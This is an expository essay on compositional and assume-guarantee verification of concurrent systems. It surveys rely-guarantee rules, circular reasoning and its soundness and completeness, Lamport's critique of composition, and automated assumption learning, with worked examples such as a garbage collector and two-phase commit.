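The argument about the loop in step 3 was informal. Hoare's rule for loops uses an invariant and, to prove termination, a quantity that decreases on every pass. Hayes, Meinicke and Jones (2025), in *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules*, list the ways another thread can interfere with this reasoning. It can break the invariant or increase the quantity that should decrease. It can also make the loop condition false between the test and the loop body, or true again after the loop has ended. Their rule has a premise for each of these.

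It also allows for loops in which a pass makes no progress of its own. Suppose a thread must lower a shared variable m to 5 if m is higher, while other threads may also lower m. The thread reads m and then uses a compare-and-swap, a machine instruction that writes a new value only if the variable still has the value just read. If another thread changed m in between, the write fails and the loop tries again. The natural quantity for showing that the loop ends is m, but a pass may not reduce it. For example, m may be 9 when the thread tests 5 < m, and another thread may then lower it to 3. The rest of the pass doesn't reduce m, but the loop ends at the next test because 5 < 3 is false. The new rule therefore accepts a pass that either reduces the quantity or makes the next test certain to fail. Likewise, the rule for recursion requires the quantity to fall before each recursive call unless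 that call is certain to make no further calls.

Hayes and colleagues also drop the assumption, made in most earlier work, that a thread evaluates a whole expression in one indivisible step. On real machines, v + v can evaluate to an odd number if another thread changes v between the two reads. They checked all their results in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

A related question is what happens to rely and guarantee conditions when one thread splits into several. Hayes and Meinicke (2026), in *Distributive Laws for Parallel Composition in Rely-Guarantee Concurrency*, prove three facts about a pair of threads:

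- Imposing a guarantee on the pair is equivalent to imposing it on each member.
- Giving a rely to the pair is generally *not* equivalent to giving it to each member.
- Giving the pair a rely r and a guarantee g together is equivalent to giving both to each member, if every change that g allows is also allowed by r.

The rely condition of a pair of parallel threads covers only changes made from outside the pair, while each thread's own rely condition must also allow for changes made by the other thread. For example, if one thread sets x to 1, the other sets x to 2, and nothing else changes x, the pair can rely on its environment to leave x unchanged. Neither thread can rely on this individually, because its environment includes the other thread.

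The parallel sieve of Eratosthenes satisfies the condition in the third law. To find the primes up to 30, the sieve starts with the set of numbers from 2 to 30 and runs threads for 2, 3, 4 and 5, each removing the larger multiples of its own number. Every thread relies on the set never growing and guarantees never to add to it, so a designer can state this once for the whole group. Each thread also guarantees to remove only larger multiples of its number, so the primes remain in the set.

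Because the laws are equations, a developer can move conditions into a group or out of it, while earlier algebraic work allowed only one direction. In a composed model, an assumption about the outside world can be copied into every submodel only if someone shows that the submodels' effects on one another also satisfy it.

### Separating private memory from shared memory

Relies and guarantees describe the entire state, so specifications become long when a program has a lot of data. In separation logic, another extension of Hoare's logic, a specification mentions only the memory that a piece of code uses. All other memory is implicitly unchanged, so nobody has to write a frame condition. But separation logic has trouble with threads that interfere. *A marriage of rely/guarantee and separation logic* (Vafeiadis and Parkinson, 2007) combines the two in a logic called RGSep, which uses rely and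 guarantee relations for shared memory and separation logic for each thread's private memory.

The test case for RGSep was a linked list in which threads lock one node at a time as they move along, and remove nodes while other threads are still using the list. In RGSep, a node can pass from shared to private memory when a thread unlinks it. The thread can then free the node regardless of what the other threads do.

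RGSep originally assumed that all threads see all writes to memory in the same order, which real processors and compilers don't always ensure. *RGSep under Release/Acquire Consistency* (Arlt and Vafeiadis, 2026) proves that the logic is also sound under a much weaker memory model, a subset of the one in the C++11 standard. The paper presents this as a simpler way to verify programs under that model than existing logics for weak memory.

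### The garbage collector that loses a node

In the array search and the sieve, threads mostly work on their own tasks and interfere only when they record results. Yatapanage (2026), in *The Complexity of Interference*, argues that this is why rely-guarantee reasoning suits these programs so well. Her own example, a garbage collector that Mordechai Ben-Ari published in 1984, has interference that is much harder to describe.

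A garbage collector finds memory that a program can no longer reach and makes it available again. Memory here is a set of linked nodes, and a node is in use if a chain of links leads to it from one of a few starting nodes, the *roots*. Two processes run at once. The *Mutator* is the program itself, which redirects and deletes links as it works. The *Collector* starts with the roots marked and goes through all the nodes. When it reaches a marked node, it marks the nodes that node links to. If the number of marked nodes has risen by the end of a round, the Collector repeats the round. Otherwise it reclaims every unmarked node.

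Suppose A and B are marked roots, A has no links, and B links to an unmarked node C. C can be lost as follows:

1. The Collector visits A, finds no links and moves on.
2. The Mutator adds a link from A to C.
3. The Mutator deletes the link from B to C.
4. The Collector visits B and finds no links. No new nodes have been marked, so it ends the round and reclaims C, although A still links to it.

Ben-Ari's algorithm prevents this by making the Mutator mark the target of any link it redirects before it changes anything else. C is then marked between steps 2 and 3, so the Collector detects that the number of marked nodes has risen and does another round.

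Verifying the Collector separately would take a rely that requires the Mutator to redirect, mark and delete in that order. But a rely relates only the state before a block of Mutator steps to the state after it, so it can't constrain anything in between. Applying the rely to each step separately doesn't help either. After step 2, A and B both link to the unmarked C. If the Mutator has just redirected A's link, it must mark C before deleting B's link. But the same links and marks can also occur when A has linked to C all along and the Collector hasn't visited A yet. Deleting B's link is then harmless, because the Collector will still find C through A. The shared memory is identical in the two cases, so no relation on it can forbid the deletion in one and allow it in the other.

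What the Mutator must guarantee depends on the size of the indivisible steps. Amadio verifies a simplified collector that finds all the nodes linked from the marked ones in a single indivisible step. There, it is enough that the Mutator never makes an unreachable node reachable. This is no longer enough once the search is split into smaller steps, because the Mutator can move a link back and forth so that the Collector always looks in the wrong place.

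One solution is to add an auxiliary variable that records which node the Mutator still has to mark. In 2019, Jones and Yatapanage used one in the Collector's rely, but this made the Collector's specification depend on details of how the Mutator works. Temporal logic can express the order directly, but the proof must then cover whole histories instead of single steps.

Yatapanage's alternative starts from what the Collector needs. The Collector has a private set of nodes, `safe`, that it may not visit again. Before the Mutator interrupts, no marked node in `safe` links to an unmarked one. Afterwards, one of two things must be true:

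- any node in use that is unmarked and linked from a marked node in `safe` can still be found through another node that the Collector has yet to deal with; or
- the number of marked nodes has risen, so there will be another round.

The Mutator can't refer to `safe`, which is private to the Collector. Under her "holds for all" rule, the Mutator's proof therefore shows, for *every* set of nodes w, that if no marked node in w links to an unmarked one beforehand, then one of the two conditions holds for w afterwards. The Collector's proof then substitutes `safe` for w, so neither specification has to mention the other process's private variables.

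The lost node example illustrates the rule. Take w to be the set containing only A. At first A has no links, so the starting condition holds. After the Mutator links A to C, C can still be found through B. If the Mutator now deletes B's link, C can't be found and the number of marked nodes is the same as before, so the proof fails, as it should. If the Mutator marks C first, the number has risen and the proof succeeds.

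The rule is simple logic, since whatever is true of every set is true of `safe`. The difficult part is finding the property, which Yatapanage did by studying how both processes work. She was still having the proofs checked by machine when she published. That matters more than usual for this algorithm, because several published proofs of it, including Ben-Ari's own, contained mistakes.

A proof can fail because an interface omits something, even when every component is correct, as with the temperature gap between the two rooms. Rely and guarantee relations omit the order and number of changes. Amadio points out that they can't prove the program with two increments either, because a relation can allow x to rise by 1 but can't limit this to one occurrence. Submodels of a power grid could have the same problem. If two of them draw on one battery, and each guarantees only that it takes at most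 10 units at a time, their guarantees don't limit the total. The modeller could add a running count to the interface, as Owicki and Gries would, but this would expose more of each submodel and leave more to recheck when one of them changes.

Exposing less has a drawback too, since it can make a program slower. Yatapanage notes that Ben-Ari's Mutator marks more nodes than necessary because it has no information about which ones the Collector has already visited. A faster version could give it that information, but the two processes could then no longer be verified separately.

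## Mutually dependent components and circular reasoning, from 1981

Jones's rule lets each thread rely on the other's guarantee, and the two rooms depend on each other in the same way. Abadi and Plotkin's *A Logical View of Composition* states the obvious general rule for such cases. Let M₁ and M₂ be the properties we want two components to have.

- The first component satisfies "M₂ implies M₁".
- The second component satisfies "M₁ implies M₂".
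- Therefore, when the two run together, M₁ and M₂ both hold.

They also point out that this rule is unsound, meaning that it can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

### Two ways the rule fails

Replace the rooms with two components that react instantly. One keeps x equal to y at every step, and the other keeps y equal to x. Each meets its room's contract, since if y stays within 10 degrees then so does x, and vice versa. But the composed system allows x = y = 1000 forever. Both assumptions are then false, so both contracts hold vacuously while the rooms are 1,000 degrees too hot. The two equations are really the same equation, and nothing in the system determines the temperature. (The algebra of contracts, which also treats a contract as an implication, contains the same loop.)

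A delay between the components prevents this failure, but not the next one. In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport (1995) describe two variables, c and d, that both start at 0. One process repeatedly copies d into c, and the other repeatedly copies c into d. Suppose the goal is for both variables to eventually become 1. Each process meets its contract because it will copy a 1 if the other variable becomes 1, but together they copy zeros forever.

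The same processes cause no trouble if the goal is that c and d always stay at 0. That is a safety property, so the argument behind Jones's rule applies, because one process would have to break its guarantee first, while the other was still keeping its own. The argument fails for "eventually 1", which is a liveness property. Its violations, which Abadi and Lamport call "sins of omission", don't happen at a particular moment, so neither process breaks its guarantee first.

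### Assuming the past to guarantee the present

Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, found a sound way to use mutual assumptions, for processes that communicate only by messages. Stark (1986), in *A Proof Technique for Rely/Guarantee Properties*, gives a clear account of their method. A process's guarantee must hold before any messages have passed. After that, if the assumption held for every shorter history, the guarantee must hold for the current one too. With time steps in place of messages, the contract becomes:

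for every n ≥ 0, if the assumption holds at steps 0 to n − 1, then the guarantee holds at steps 0 to n.

When n = 0 there are no earlier steps, so the guarantee must hold at the start whatever the environment does.

Both rooms meet this stronger contract, because they start within 10 degrees and the local check uses only the temperatures one step before. It follows by induction that neither room ever leaves the limit:

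1. At step 0, both contracts guarantee the limit without assuming anything.
2. Suppose both rooms have stayed within 10 degrees at steps 0 to n − 1. Then both assumptions have held up to step n − 1, so both guarantees hold at step n.

The induction uses only the contracts, so it works for any two components that meet them. The instant link x = y does not meet its contract, because at step 0 it would have to keep x within 10 degrees whatever the value of y, and y could be 1000. Checking that component alone exposes the problem before integration.

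With the thinner wall, which lets through 0.6 of the neighbour's deviation, the local check gives 0.5·10 + 0.6·10 = 11 and fails. This failure is correct, because the deviations then grow at every step. Changing the limits doesn't help, because both checks pass only if the first room's limit is at least 1.2 times the second room's and vice versa, which is impossible for positive limits.

Sometimes different limits do help. Suppose 0.6 of the second room's deviation reaches the first, but only 0.4 of the first room's reaches the second. Limits of 10 and 10 fail, but limits of 10 for the first room and 8.2 for the second pass, since 5 + 4.92 = 9.92 and 4.1 + 4 = 8.1. A failed check may therefore mean that the system is unsafe or only that somebody chose the wrong limits for the contracts.

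Misra and Chandy's theorem also covers a system that has an environment of its own. Suppose a tenth of a corridor's deviation z enters each room at every step, so that x becomes 0.5x + 0.4y + 0.1z, and similarly for y. The two rooms together should meet the contract "if the corridor stays within 10 degrees, so do both rooms". The theorem requires two checks in addition to the local ones. The components' guarantees must together imply the guarantee of the whole, and these guarantees plus the assumption about the environment must imply every component's assumption. Both clearly hold here. The local checks also hold, but with no margin, because the deviation can now reach 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 degrees.

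All of this depends on there being a next step. Differential equations don't have one, so feedback in continuous time needs a different argument.

### The composition theorem

Abadi and Lamport extended the method to contracts that may include liveness properties. They explain why the plain implication "E implies M", where E is the assumption and M is the guarantee, is too weak. Suppose the first room jumps to 50 degrees at step 3, and its neighbour satisfies the assumption until step 7, when it also jumps to 50. Over the whole history the assumption is false, so the implication is true, even though the first room broke its guarantee four steps before the assumption failed. A component could exploit this freedom only by predicting that its environment would violate the assumption. No component can do that, so a contract that forbids such histories allows the same implementations and is much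 easier to compose.

Their replacement, written here as E ▷ M, means that M outlasts E by at least one step. It has two parts:

- over the whole history, E implies M;
- for every n ≥ 0, if E holds for the first n states, then M holds for the first n + 1.

A finite run of states counts as satisfying a property if some continuation of it satisfies the property. Every finite run therefore counts as satisfying the liveness property that c eventually becomes 1, because the run can still be continued so that c does.

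The theorem also uses the *safety closure* of a property P, written C(P), which is the strongest safety property that P implies. For example, the closure of "x never strays more than 10 degrees and eventually comes within 1" is "x never strays more than 10 degrees". Every history satisfies the closure of "c eventually becomes 1".

Suppose now that the components have contracts E₁ ▷ M₁, E₂ ▷ M₂ and so on. To show that the whole system satisfies E ▷ M, it is enough to prove three things:

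1. C(E) and all the closures C(M₁), C(M₂), … together imply each component's assumption Eᵢ.
2. The same closures imply C(M), and C(M) survives for one step after E fails.
3. E and all the guarantees M₁, M₂, … together imply M.

For the rooms and the corridor, all three conditions follow immediately from the limits. None of them contains the operator ▷, so engineers can prove them with the methods they already use for complete systems.

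The closures in the first condition prevent unsound circular arguments by requiring each assumption to follow from the safety parts of the guarantees alone. For the two copying processes, the safety part of "d eventually becomes 1" allows every behavior, so it can't imply the first process's assumption, and the theorem doesn't apply.

In practice, assumptions must therefore be safety properties. If a component needs something to happen eventually, that condition can go into its guarantee instead. For example, a queue might guarantee that it keeps delivering items if the receiver keeps acknowledging them.

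Abadi and Lamport test the theorem on two queues in series, each with space for N items. Together they should act as one queue with space for 2N + 1 items, because the channel between them can also hold one. The first attempt at the proof fails in their preferred style of model, where only one component acts at a time. The first queue's contract doesn't mention the pair's output, and the second queue's contract doesn't mention the pair's input. Together, the contracts therefore allow one queue to accept an item at the moment the other releases one, which the specification of the large queue forbids. The proof works once they add the assumption that different components never change their outputs simultaneously. This assumption concerns a modelling convention, and teams that write submodels separately could easily leave it out.

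### Delays in reactive modules

Another approach is to rule out instant loops when connecting the components. *Reactive Modules* (Alur and Henzinger, 1999) presents a modelling language for hardware and software in which time advances in rounds. Every variable has an old value at the start of a round and a new value at the end. A component can *read* another variable's old value or *await* its new one. If x reads y, it copies y with a delay of one round, and if x awaits y, it copies y instantly but must update after y. Two modules can be composed only if they control different variables and their combined awaits contain no cycle. With the instant links x = y and y = x, each variable awaits the other, so the language does not allow the links to be composed.

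One delay anywhere in the loop is enough. Suppose the second room updates first, and the first room then uses its neighbour's new temperature. Starting from (10, 10), y becomes 0.5·10 + 0.4·10 = 9, and x becomes 0.5·10 + 0.4·9 = 8.6. The induction now goes through the rooms in order within each round before moving to the next.

With loops under control, a circular rule becomes available for refinement. Let P₁ and P₂ be detailed designs, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be simpler specifications of them. To show that P₁ and P₂ together implement Q₁ and Q₂, Alur and Henzinger prove that, apart from conditions on the interfaces, two checks are enough:

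- P₁ running with Q₂ implements Q₁;
- Q₁ running with P₂ implements Q₂.

No check combines the two detailed designs, whose joint state space is usually the largest. The proof also requires that a module can never block, so that every finite history has a continuation.

An example in Abadi and Lamport's paper shows why the other component's specification is needed. Two processes compute the greatest common divisor of a and b. Whenever a > b, the first process subtracts b from a, and whenever b > a, the second subtracts a from b. If a starts at 12 and b at 18, b becomes 6, then a becomes 6, and the processes stop. A refined version of the first process copies b into a private variable and does the subtraction later. By itself, the refined process doesn't implement the original, because b might change in between and it would subtract an outdated value. It does implement the original when combined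 with the second process's specification, because that process changes b only when b > a. The same argument applies to a refined second process, and a similar theorem then shows that the two refined processes together implement the original two.

The ban on cycles also excludes some harmless designs. A transparent latch is a circuit that passes its input through while a control signal is on and keeps its old output while the signal is off. If two latches are connected in a ring and have opposite control signals, only one passes its input through at any moment, so there is never a real loop. The test still rejects the ring, because it depends only on which variables can await which, whatever their values. Alur and Henzinger avoid this problem by modelling a clock cycle as several rounds, with a delay in each latch, and then merging the rounds into one.

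### Circular proofs that something eventually happens

Delays don't help the two copying processes, which already have them. Yet real systems do contain components that depend on one another to make progress. The example in McMillan, in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, from 1999, is a processor that executes instructions out of order. Each instruction waits in a slot until its operands, the values it works on, have arrived. The proof that no instruction gets stuck has two claims:

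- *Operands:* every waiting instruction eventually receives its operands.
- *Results:* every waiting instruction eventually produces its result.

An instruction can't produce a result without operands, and its operands are the results of other instructions, so each claim depends on the other.

The argument avoids circularity because an instruction can use results only from instructions that entered the processor before it. McMillan therefore does induction on the time an instruction enters. To prove that an instruction entering at time t gets its operands, he assumes that every instruction that entered by time t − 1 eventually produces a result, possibly well after t.

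In the general rule, the user draws an arrow from each claim to every claim whose proof uses it. An arrow is *delayed* if the proof at time t uses the claim only up to time t − 1. Every cycle of arrows must include at least one delayed arrow. This makes the order of the argument *well-founded*, which means tracing a claim back through its assumptions always ends. In the processor, the arrow from results to operands is delayed, but the arrow from operands to results is not.

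McMillan's tool split the proof into five model-checking tasks with at most 20 state variables each, and finished in 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II. The result holds for any number of registers, slots and execution units, as long as the circuits allocating access to them are fair. In *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, Rushby (2001) checked the rule's soundness with the theorem prover PVS.

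The rule fails at step 0 for the two copying processes. There is no earlier step to assume anything about, so we would have to prove without assumptions that c eventually becomes 1, which is false.

Stark published a liveness rule in 1986 that doesn't use time steps. For each pair of components, the designer writes a condition that the first must meet and the second can rely on. Each component's assumption must follow from the conditions it relies on, and its guarantee must imply the conditions it must meet. In every possible run, every cycle of these conditions must also include at least one that holds.

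The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system fails even though its environment satisfies the system's assumptions. Then some component violated its guarantee, which can happen only if that component's own assumption was false. That assumption was false because another component violated a guarantee the first one relied on, and the same reasoning applies to that component. Since there are finitely many components, repeating this step eventually leads back to one already visited. This gives a cycle in which every guarantee was violated, which the last condition rules out.

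One of Stark's examples is a ring of nodes that pass around a single token, where only the node with the token may let its user into a critical section. Each node depends on its neighbour to send the token when asked. If every neighbour failed to do this in the same run, every node would wait forever for the token, which is impossible because one of them must have it. This argument relies on there always being exactly one token, which is a property of the whole ring and so cannot be checked one node at a time.

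### Rules that miss true properties

All of these repaired rules are sound. A rule is *complete* if it can prove every true property of a composed system. In *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*, Namjoshi and Trefler show with very small examples that two of the rules are not complete.

Their example against a rule derived from McMillan's is a pair of programs that behave like jugglers. At every step, each juggler moves a ball from left hand to right and throws the ball in the right hand to the other's left. All four hands start full, so they stay full. But a proof that neither left hand is ever empty fails if it mentions only the left hands. The first juggler's left hand receives its ball from the partner's right hand, which none of the assumptions cover. If the partner's right hand were empty, the first juggler's left hand would be empty one step later.

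The example against Abadi and Lamport's rule involves liveness. One component keeps copying y into x. The other keeps setting y to true, and can let it go back to false only when x is true. So x becomes true infinitely often. Proving this requires assuming, for the first component, that y keeps becoming true. The rule allows only assumptions that follow from the safety parts of the specifications, and these specifications have none.

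Abadi and Lamport had described their rules for such proofs as complete, but added that the result was "of no significance". One way to make such a rule complete is to treat the entire system as a single component with no assumption, but then there is no decomposition. They say a rule saves work only when the proof can be split into parts with simple assumptions, and Lamport later argued that this seldom happens. Namjoshi and Trefler insist on checking the given components separately.

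Their own circular rule is both sound and complete. Besides the main properties g₁ and g₂, the user may choose two helper properties, h₁ and h₂. The obligations are:

- the first component satisfies (h₂ and g₂) ▷ (h₁ and (h₂ implies g₁));
- the second component satisfies (h₁ and g₁) ▷ (h₂ and (h₁ implies g₂)).

The soundness proof is again an induction over time. If all four properties have held at every earlier step, both helpers hold at the current step. Each main property then follows from the other component's helper at the same step. For the jugglers, "the right hand is full" suffices as each helper.

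The rule can be complete and still save little work. Namjoshi and Trefler prove completeness by choosing a helper for each component that describes everything the component can do at its interface. The helper uses only the variables that the components share, but it could still be very long if the interface is complicated.

They also show that any proof with this circular rule can be converted into a non-circular one. For the rooms, we first prove that the first room satisfies "if y has been within 10 degrees at every earlier step, then x is within 10 degrees now", which is true in any surroundings. We then use this property as an ordinary assumption about the second room's environment and prove both limits. The induction over time is still necessary, but it now happens inside the second proof. Circular rules can therefore be more convenient, but they can't prove more than non-circular ones.

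### Why no local test can approve every valid case

A result from 2003 seems to contradict the existence of a complete circular rule. Maier, in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete*, considers rules that consist of the two circular premises, the desired conclusion and a *side condition*, which determines when someone may use the rule. The ban on cycles of awaits is a side condition of this kind. His definitions are:

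- A rule is *complete* if its side condition holds in every case where the premises and the conclusion are true.
- A rule is *compositional* if no premise involves both components, and the side condition is a combination of finitely many yes-or-no tests, each of which examines at most one component (along with the properties).

For example, suppose a lamp can flash only when two components both allow it. The two are chosen from a set numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, where component k allows a flash only at step k. The goal is to prove that the lamp never flashes, and each component may assume this same property. Both premises are trivially true because the conclusion of each is also its assumption.

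The conclusion is true for some pairs of components and false for others. With components 3 and 5, the lamp can never flash, so a complete rule must accept them, but with two copies of component 3, it can flash at step 3, so a sound rule must reject them. In effect, the side condition must determine whether the two components are the same.

Separate tests can't do this. Suppose the side condition applies ten yes-or-no tests to the first component. These have 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so among 1,025 components at least two, i and j, must give the same answers. The side condition then gives the same verdict on i paired with j as on j paired with j, although it should accept one pair and reject the other. Adding tests only raises the number of components the argument needs, and there are always enough because there is one for every time step. Maier proves the same for every circular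 rule of this type in the usual models of behaviour. Better tests on individual modules may therefore accept the ring of latches, but they will always reject some other harmless combination.

Namjoshi and Trefler's rule is compositional in this sense, but it is complete in a different sense from Maier's. For every true conclusion, there is *some* choice of helper properties that makes the proof work. For components 3 and 5, the helpers could be "the lamp flashes at no step except 3" and "the lamp flashes at no step except 5". Maier's completeness concerns what follows from a fixed set of properties, with nothing added. He discusses their result and concludes from his theorem that any sound, compositional circular rule that is complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense must use helper properties that don't appear in the conclusion.

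The alternative is a side condition that examines both components at once. Maier's doctoral thesis, *A Lattice-Theoretic Framework For Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2003), identifies one, *non-blockingness*, that makes circular rules sound and complete in both senses. But checking it can involve the composed system, which the engineer was trying to avoid analyzing. Maier suggests that compositional rules usually suit automatic tools better, even though they sometimes don't apply, because state explosion is the main problem for such tools, while people who write proofs by hand may prefer a complete rule.

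## Whether decomposition saves work, from 1997

A sound rule for combining contracts is useful only if applying it takes less work than verifying the whole system directly. In "Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder" (December 1997), Lamport argued that it usually takes more, although he and Abadi had published one of the main composition theorems two years earlier.

### The same proof with extra steps

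The two rooms illustrate his argument. A direct proof that neither room strays more than 10 degrees uses an *inductive invariant*, which is a condition that is true at the start, is preserved by every step, and implies the property we want. Here it is "|x| ≤ 10 and |y| ≤ 10". To show that a step preserves it, we do one sum for each room, and both come to 9. The contract proof contains the same two sums, but we must also write down two assumptions, show that each follows from the other room's guarantee, and check that the circular rule applies. Contracts don't help with the difficult part, which is choosing the limits. When more heat flowed one way than the other, limits of 10 and 10 failed but 10 and 8.2 worked.

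Lamport thinks this is true in general. If each component has its own formula, composing the components means joining the formulas with "and". His example is again the clock that shows hours and minutes. In the direct description, every step changes the hour display *or* the minute display, and a proof covers the two cases in turn. In the component description, the clock is the hour display's formula *and* the minute display's formula. Elementary logic turns one description into the other, so switching between them only rearranges the top level of the proof.

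Mathematicians also split direct proofs into cases and lemmas, and a short summary of one component can be a lemma if it would help in reasoning about another. Contracts allow only splits along component boundaries. Lamport compares this to checking a bridge design by dividing it into smaller bridges, which may occasionally be useful but is hardly a good general method.

Lamport adds two rules of thumb. A proof's length is proportional to the design's length times the invariant's length, and the invariant's length is proportional to the design's length. A design ten times as long therefore needs a proof a hundred times as long. He compares a 50-line caching algorithm with a 1,900-line protocol for a real computer's caches, and expects the second proof to be about 1,500 times as long.

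Because of this growth, splitting a design of length L into n equal parts would reduce the total from L² to n·(L/n)² = L²/n if each part had an invariant that concerned only itself. But Lamport points out that when components communicate, their invariants have to mention each other's variables. The saving therefore depends on how briefly each component's neighbours can be described.

### When the extra work is worth it

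Lamport grants that a decomposition theorem is worthwhile if the parts are small enough for a model checker, because a computer can then do most of the verification. His example is a 64-bit multiplier that he verified with Robert Kurshan in 1993. He also accepts that compositional reasoning is unavoidable for a component used in several systems. But he thought this was unlikely to matter in practice for another 15 years, since engineers rarely wrote formal specifications of any kind.

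For a carmaker that buys its brakes from a supplier, however, the second case is normal. The supplier may sell the same controller to several carmakers and may never see the full design of any of their cars. Lamport's comparison assumes that somebody has the complete design and could write the direct proof.

The other reply is that state explosion affects computers more than people. A person who proves an invariant never lists a system's joint states, but a model checker may have to hold them in memory, as Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu note. So decomposition can save a computer a great deal of work even when it saves a person none.

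That still leaves the assumptions to be written. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani, in *You Assume, We Guarantee* (1998), tried contracts on large verification problems and found that they offered no instant solutions. Success depended on building suitable abstraction modules, simplified models that stand in for a component's neighbours. Two years later, in *Decomposing refinement proofs using assume-guarantee reasoning* (2000), they still considered decomposition necessary for designs with very large state spaces.

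### Learning an assumption automatically

Most work on finding assumptions automatically uses a rule with no circularity. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ when component M has property P in every environment that satisfies A. Then

⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩ together give ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩,

where M₁ ∥ M₂ is the two components composed. M₂ has to satisfy A without assuming anything in return.

The *weakest assumption* allows every sequence of actions that cannot make M₁ violate property P. If the composed system has P, the rule can always prove it using the weakest assumption. *Automated Compositional Verification* (Păsăreanu, 2012), a set of lecture slides, covers both computing an assumption directly and learning one by trial and error.

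Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu introduced the learning approach in 2003. It uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for reconstructing an unknown finite-state machine from answers to questions about it. Here, a model checker supplies the answers:

1. *Membership queries.* The tool runs M₁ on short sequences of actions and records which ones can make it violate P.
2. *Candidate.* It builds a small machine A that fits the results.
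3. *First check.* It tests whether M₁ has property P in every environment that satisfies A. If not, the checker returns a sequence that A allows but that makes M₁ violate P. A is too weak, and the tool refines it using that sequence.
4. *Second check.* It tests whether M₂ satisfies A. If so, the whole system has property P. If not, the checker returns a sequence that M₂ can produce but A forbids, and the tool runs M₁ on it. If P fails, the system has a real error. Otherwise A is too strong, and the tool refines it.

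For example, let M₁ be a tank that holds one load of water and starts empty, and let M₂ be a controller that alternates between two actions, *fill* and *drain*. Filling a full tank is harmless because the extra water leaves through an overflow pipe. Draining an empty tank makes the pump run dry, and P is the property that the pump never runs dry.

The first queries show that doing nothing is safe, that *fill* is safe, and that *drain* is not. The simplest machine that fits these results allows any number of fills and no drains. It passes the first check because the pump can't run dry if it is never used. It fails the second check because the controller can produce *fill, drain*. The tank handles that sequence safely, so the candidate is too strong.

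The counterexample shows that a drain is unsafe at the start but safe right after a fill, so the tool gives the machine a separate state for each situation. Further queries show that *fill, fill, drain* is safe and *fill, drain, drain* is not, so a second fill leaves the machine in the same state and a drain returns it to the start state. The new candidate is "every drain comes immediately after a fill". It passes both checks, so the pump never runs dry.

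Small changes to the example produce the other outcomes. If the controller drains twice after each fill, the second candidate fails on *fill, drain, drain*, which does make the pump run dry, so the tool reports a real error. If the tank has no overflow pipe and P also forbids spills, the first candidate is too weak and fails the first check on *fill, fill*.

If the components are finite, the loop always ends, because each refinement adds at least one state to the candidate, which never becomes larger than the smallest machine for the weakest assumption. But that machine can be exponentially larger than M₁. In the tank example, the learned assumption has two states for safe histories, one for an empty tank and one for a full tank, so it is as complicated as the tank and saves no work. The method helps when a much smaller assumption passes both checks.

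### Trying every split

Cobleigh was also one of the first to test whether the method saves work. His doctoral thesis, *Automating and evaluating assume-guarantee reasoning*, presents a learning algorithm and then compares the method with checking each system whole. For the comparison, he, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke took a set of systems and properties and considered every way of dividing each system in two. Ten tasks can be divided into two groups in 511 ways. They used two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks.

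The results, published in full in *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), were discouraging. The contract method could verify a property on a larger system than whole-system checking could in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke first reported the study in 2006 and wrote that it "raises doubts about the usefulness of assume-guarantee reasoning". The 2008 paper is a little more hopeful and treats the results as a guide to further research.

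This is stronger evidence than a failure with one badly chosen split, because the study considered all the two-way splits. It doesn't rule out that decomposition could save work with three or more parts, or with assumptions written by people who understand the design. An engineer can also reuse an assumption in later projects, while the experiment counted only the work of verifying each system once.

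Nam and Alur reported much better results in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*. Their tool chose how to split the model as well as learning the assumption. In some cases, it outperformed NuSMV, a standard model checker, by two or three orders of magnitude.

The two findings can be reconciled. Suppose each extra task multiplies the number of joint states by 10, and checking time grows in proportion. A method that is 1,000 times faster can handle only three more tasks in the same time. A large speedup on one system may therefore extend the method's reach by only "a few sizes", unless the work the assumption requires grows more slowly than the system.

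A circular rule can sometimes use smaller assumptions, because each component's assumption may depend on the other component behaving correctly. Elkader, Grumberg and colleagues automated such a rule in work published from 2015. Their tool collects counterexamples from both components and uses a logic solver to find the smallest pair of assumptions consistent with all of them. The assumptions were generally smaller than those found by non-circular methods, and the tool was significantly faster on the larger examples. Because the comparison was with other compositional tools, it helps in choosing which rule to automate but doesn't show whether decomposition saves work.

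### Finding invariants one component at a time

These learning tools need components with finitely many states, so in general they can't prove that a protocol works for every number of servers. Such a proof needs an inductive invariant, which Lamport considered one of the hard parts. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), Dardik and Kang tested whether decomposition makes invariants easier to find for protocols written in TLA+, Lamport's specification language.

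They argue that invariants become complicated mainly because every step of the entire system has to preserve them. Their method gives each component its own *local* invariant, which only that component's steps have to preserve, given the component's assumption. The conjunction of the local invariants is an inductive invariant for the whole system.

The first test was two-phase commit, a protocol that lets several databases agree on whether to carry out a transaction. Each database sends a message to a manager when it is prepared to commit. If all of them are prepared, the manager sends them an instruction to commit. Otherwise it sends an instruction to abort. The protocol must ensure that no database commits if another aborts, even though messages can arrive late, out of order or not at all.

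Dardik and Kang divided the protocol into the manager, the network and the databases, and linked them in a chain of contracts:

- The manager guarantees that it sends a commit only after receiving a "prepared" message from every database, and that it never sends both a commit and an abort.
- The network assumes this, and guarantees the same pattern in terms of the messages that the databases send and receive.
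- The databases assume the network's guarantee, and guarantee that they never disagree.

The contracts use auxiliary variables that record whether each message has ever been sent or received, like `a_done` and `b_done` in the proof of two increments.

Endive, an automatic tool for finding invariants, took 34.82 seconds on the whole protocol. On the parts, it took 6.13 seconds for the manager, 30.43 for the network and 15.44 for the databases. If the three searches run in parallel, they finish only about four seconds sooner than the direct search, because the network alone takes nearly as long as the whole protocol. If they run one after another, they take 52 seconds, 49% longer than the direct search. Neither figure includes the time Dardik and Kang spent dividing the protocol and writing the contracts by hand.

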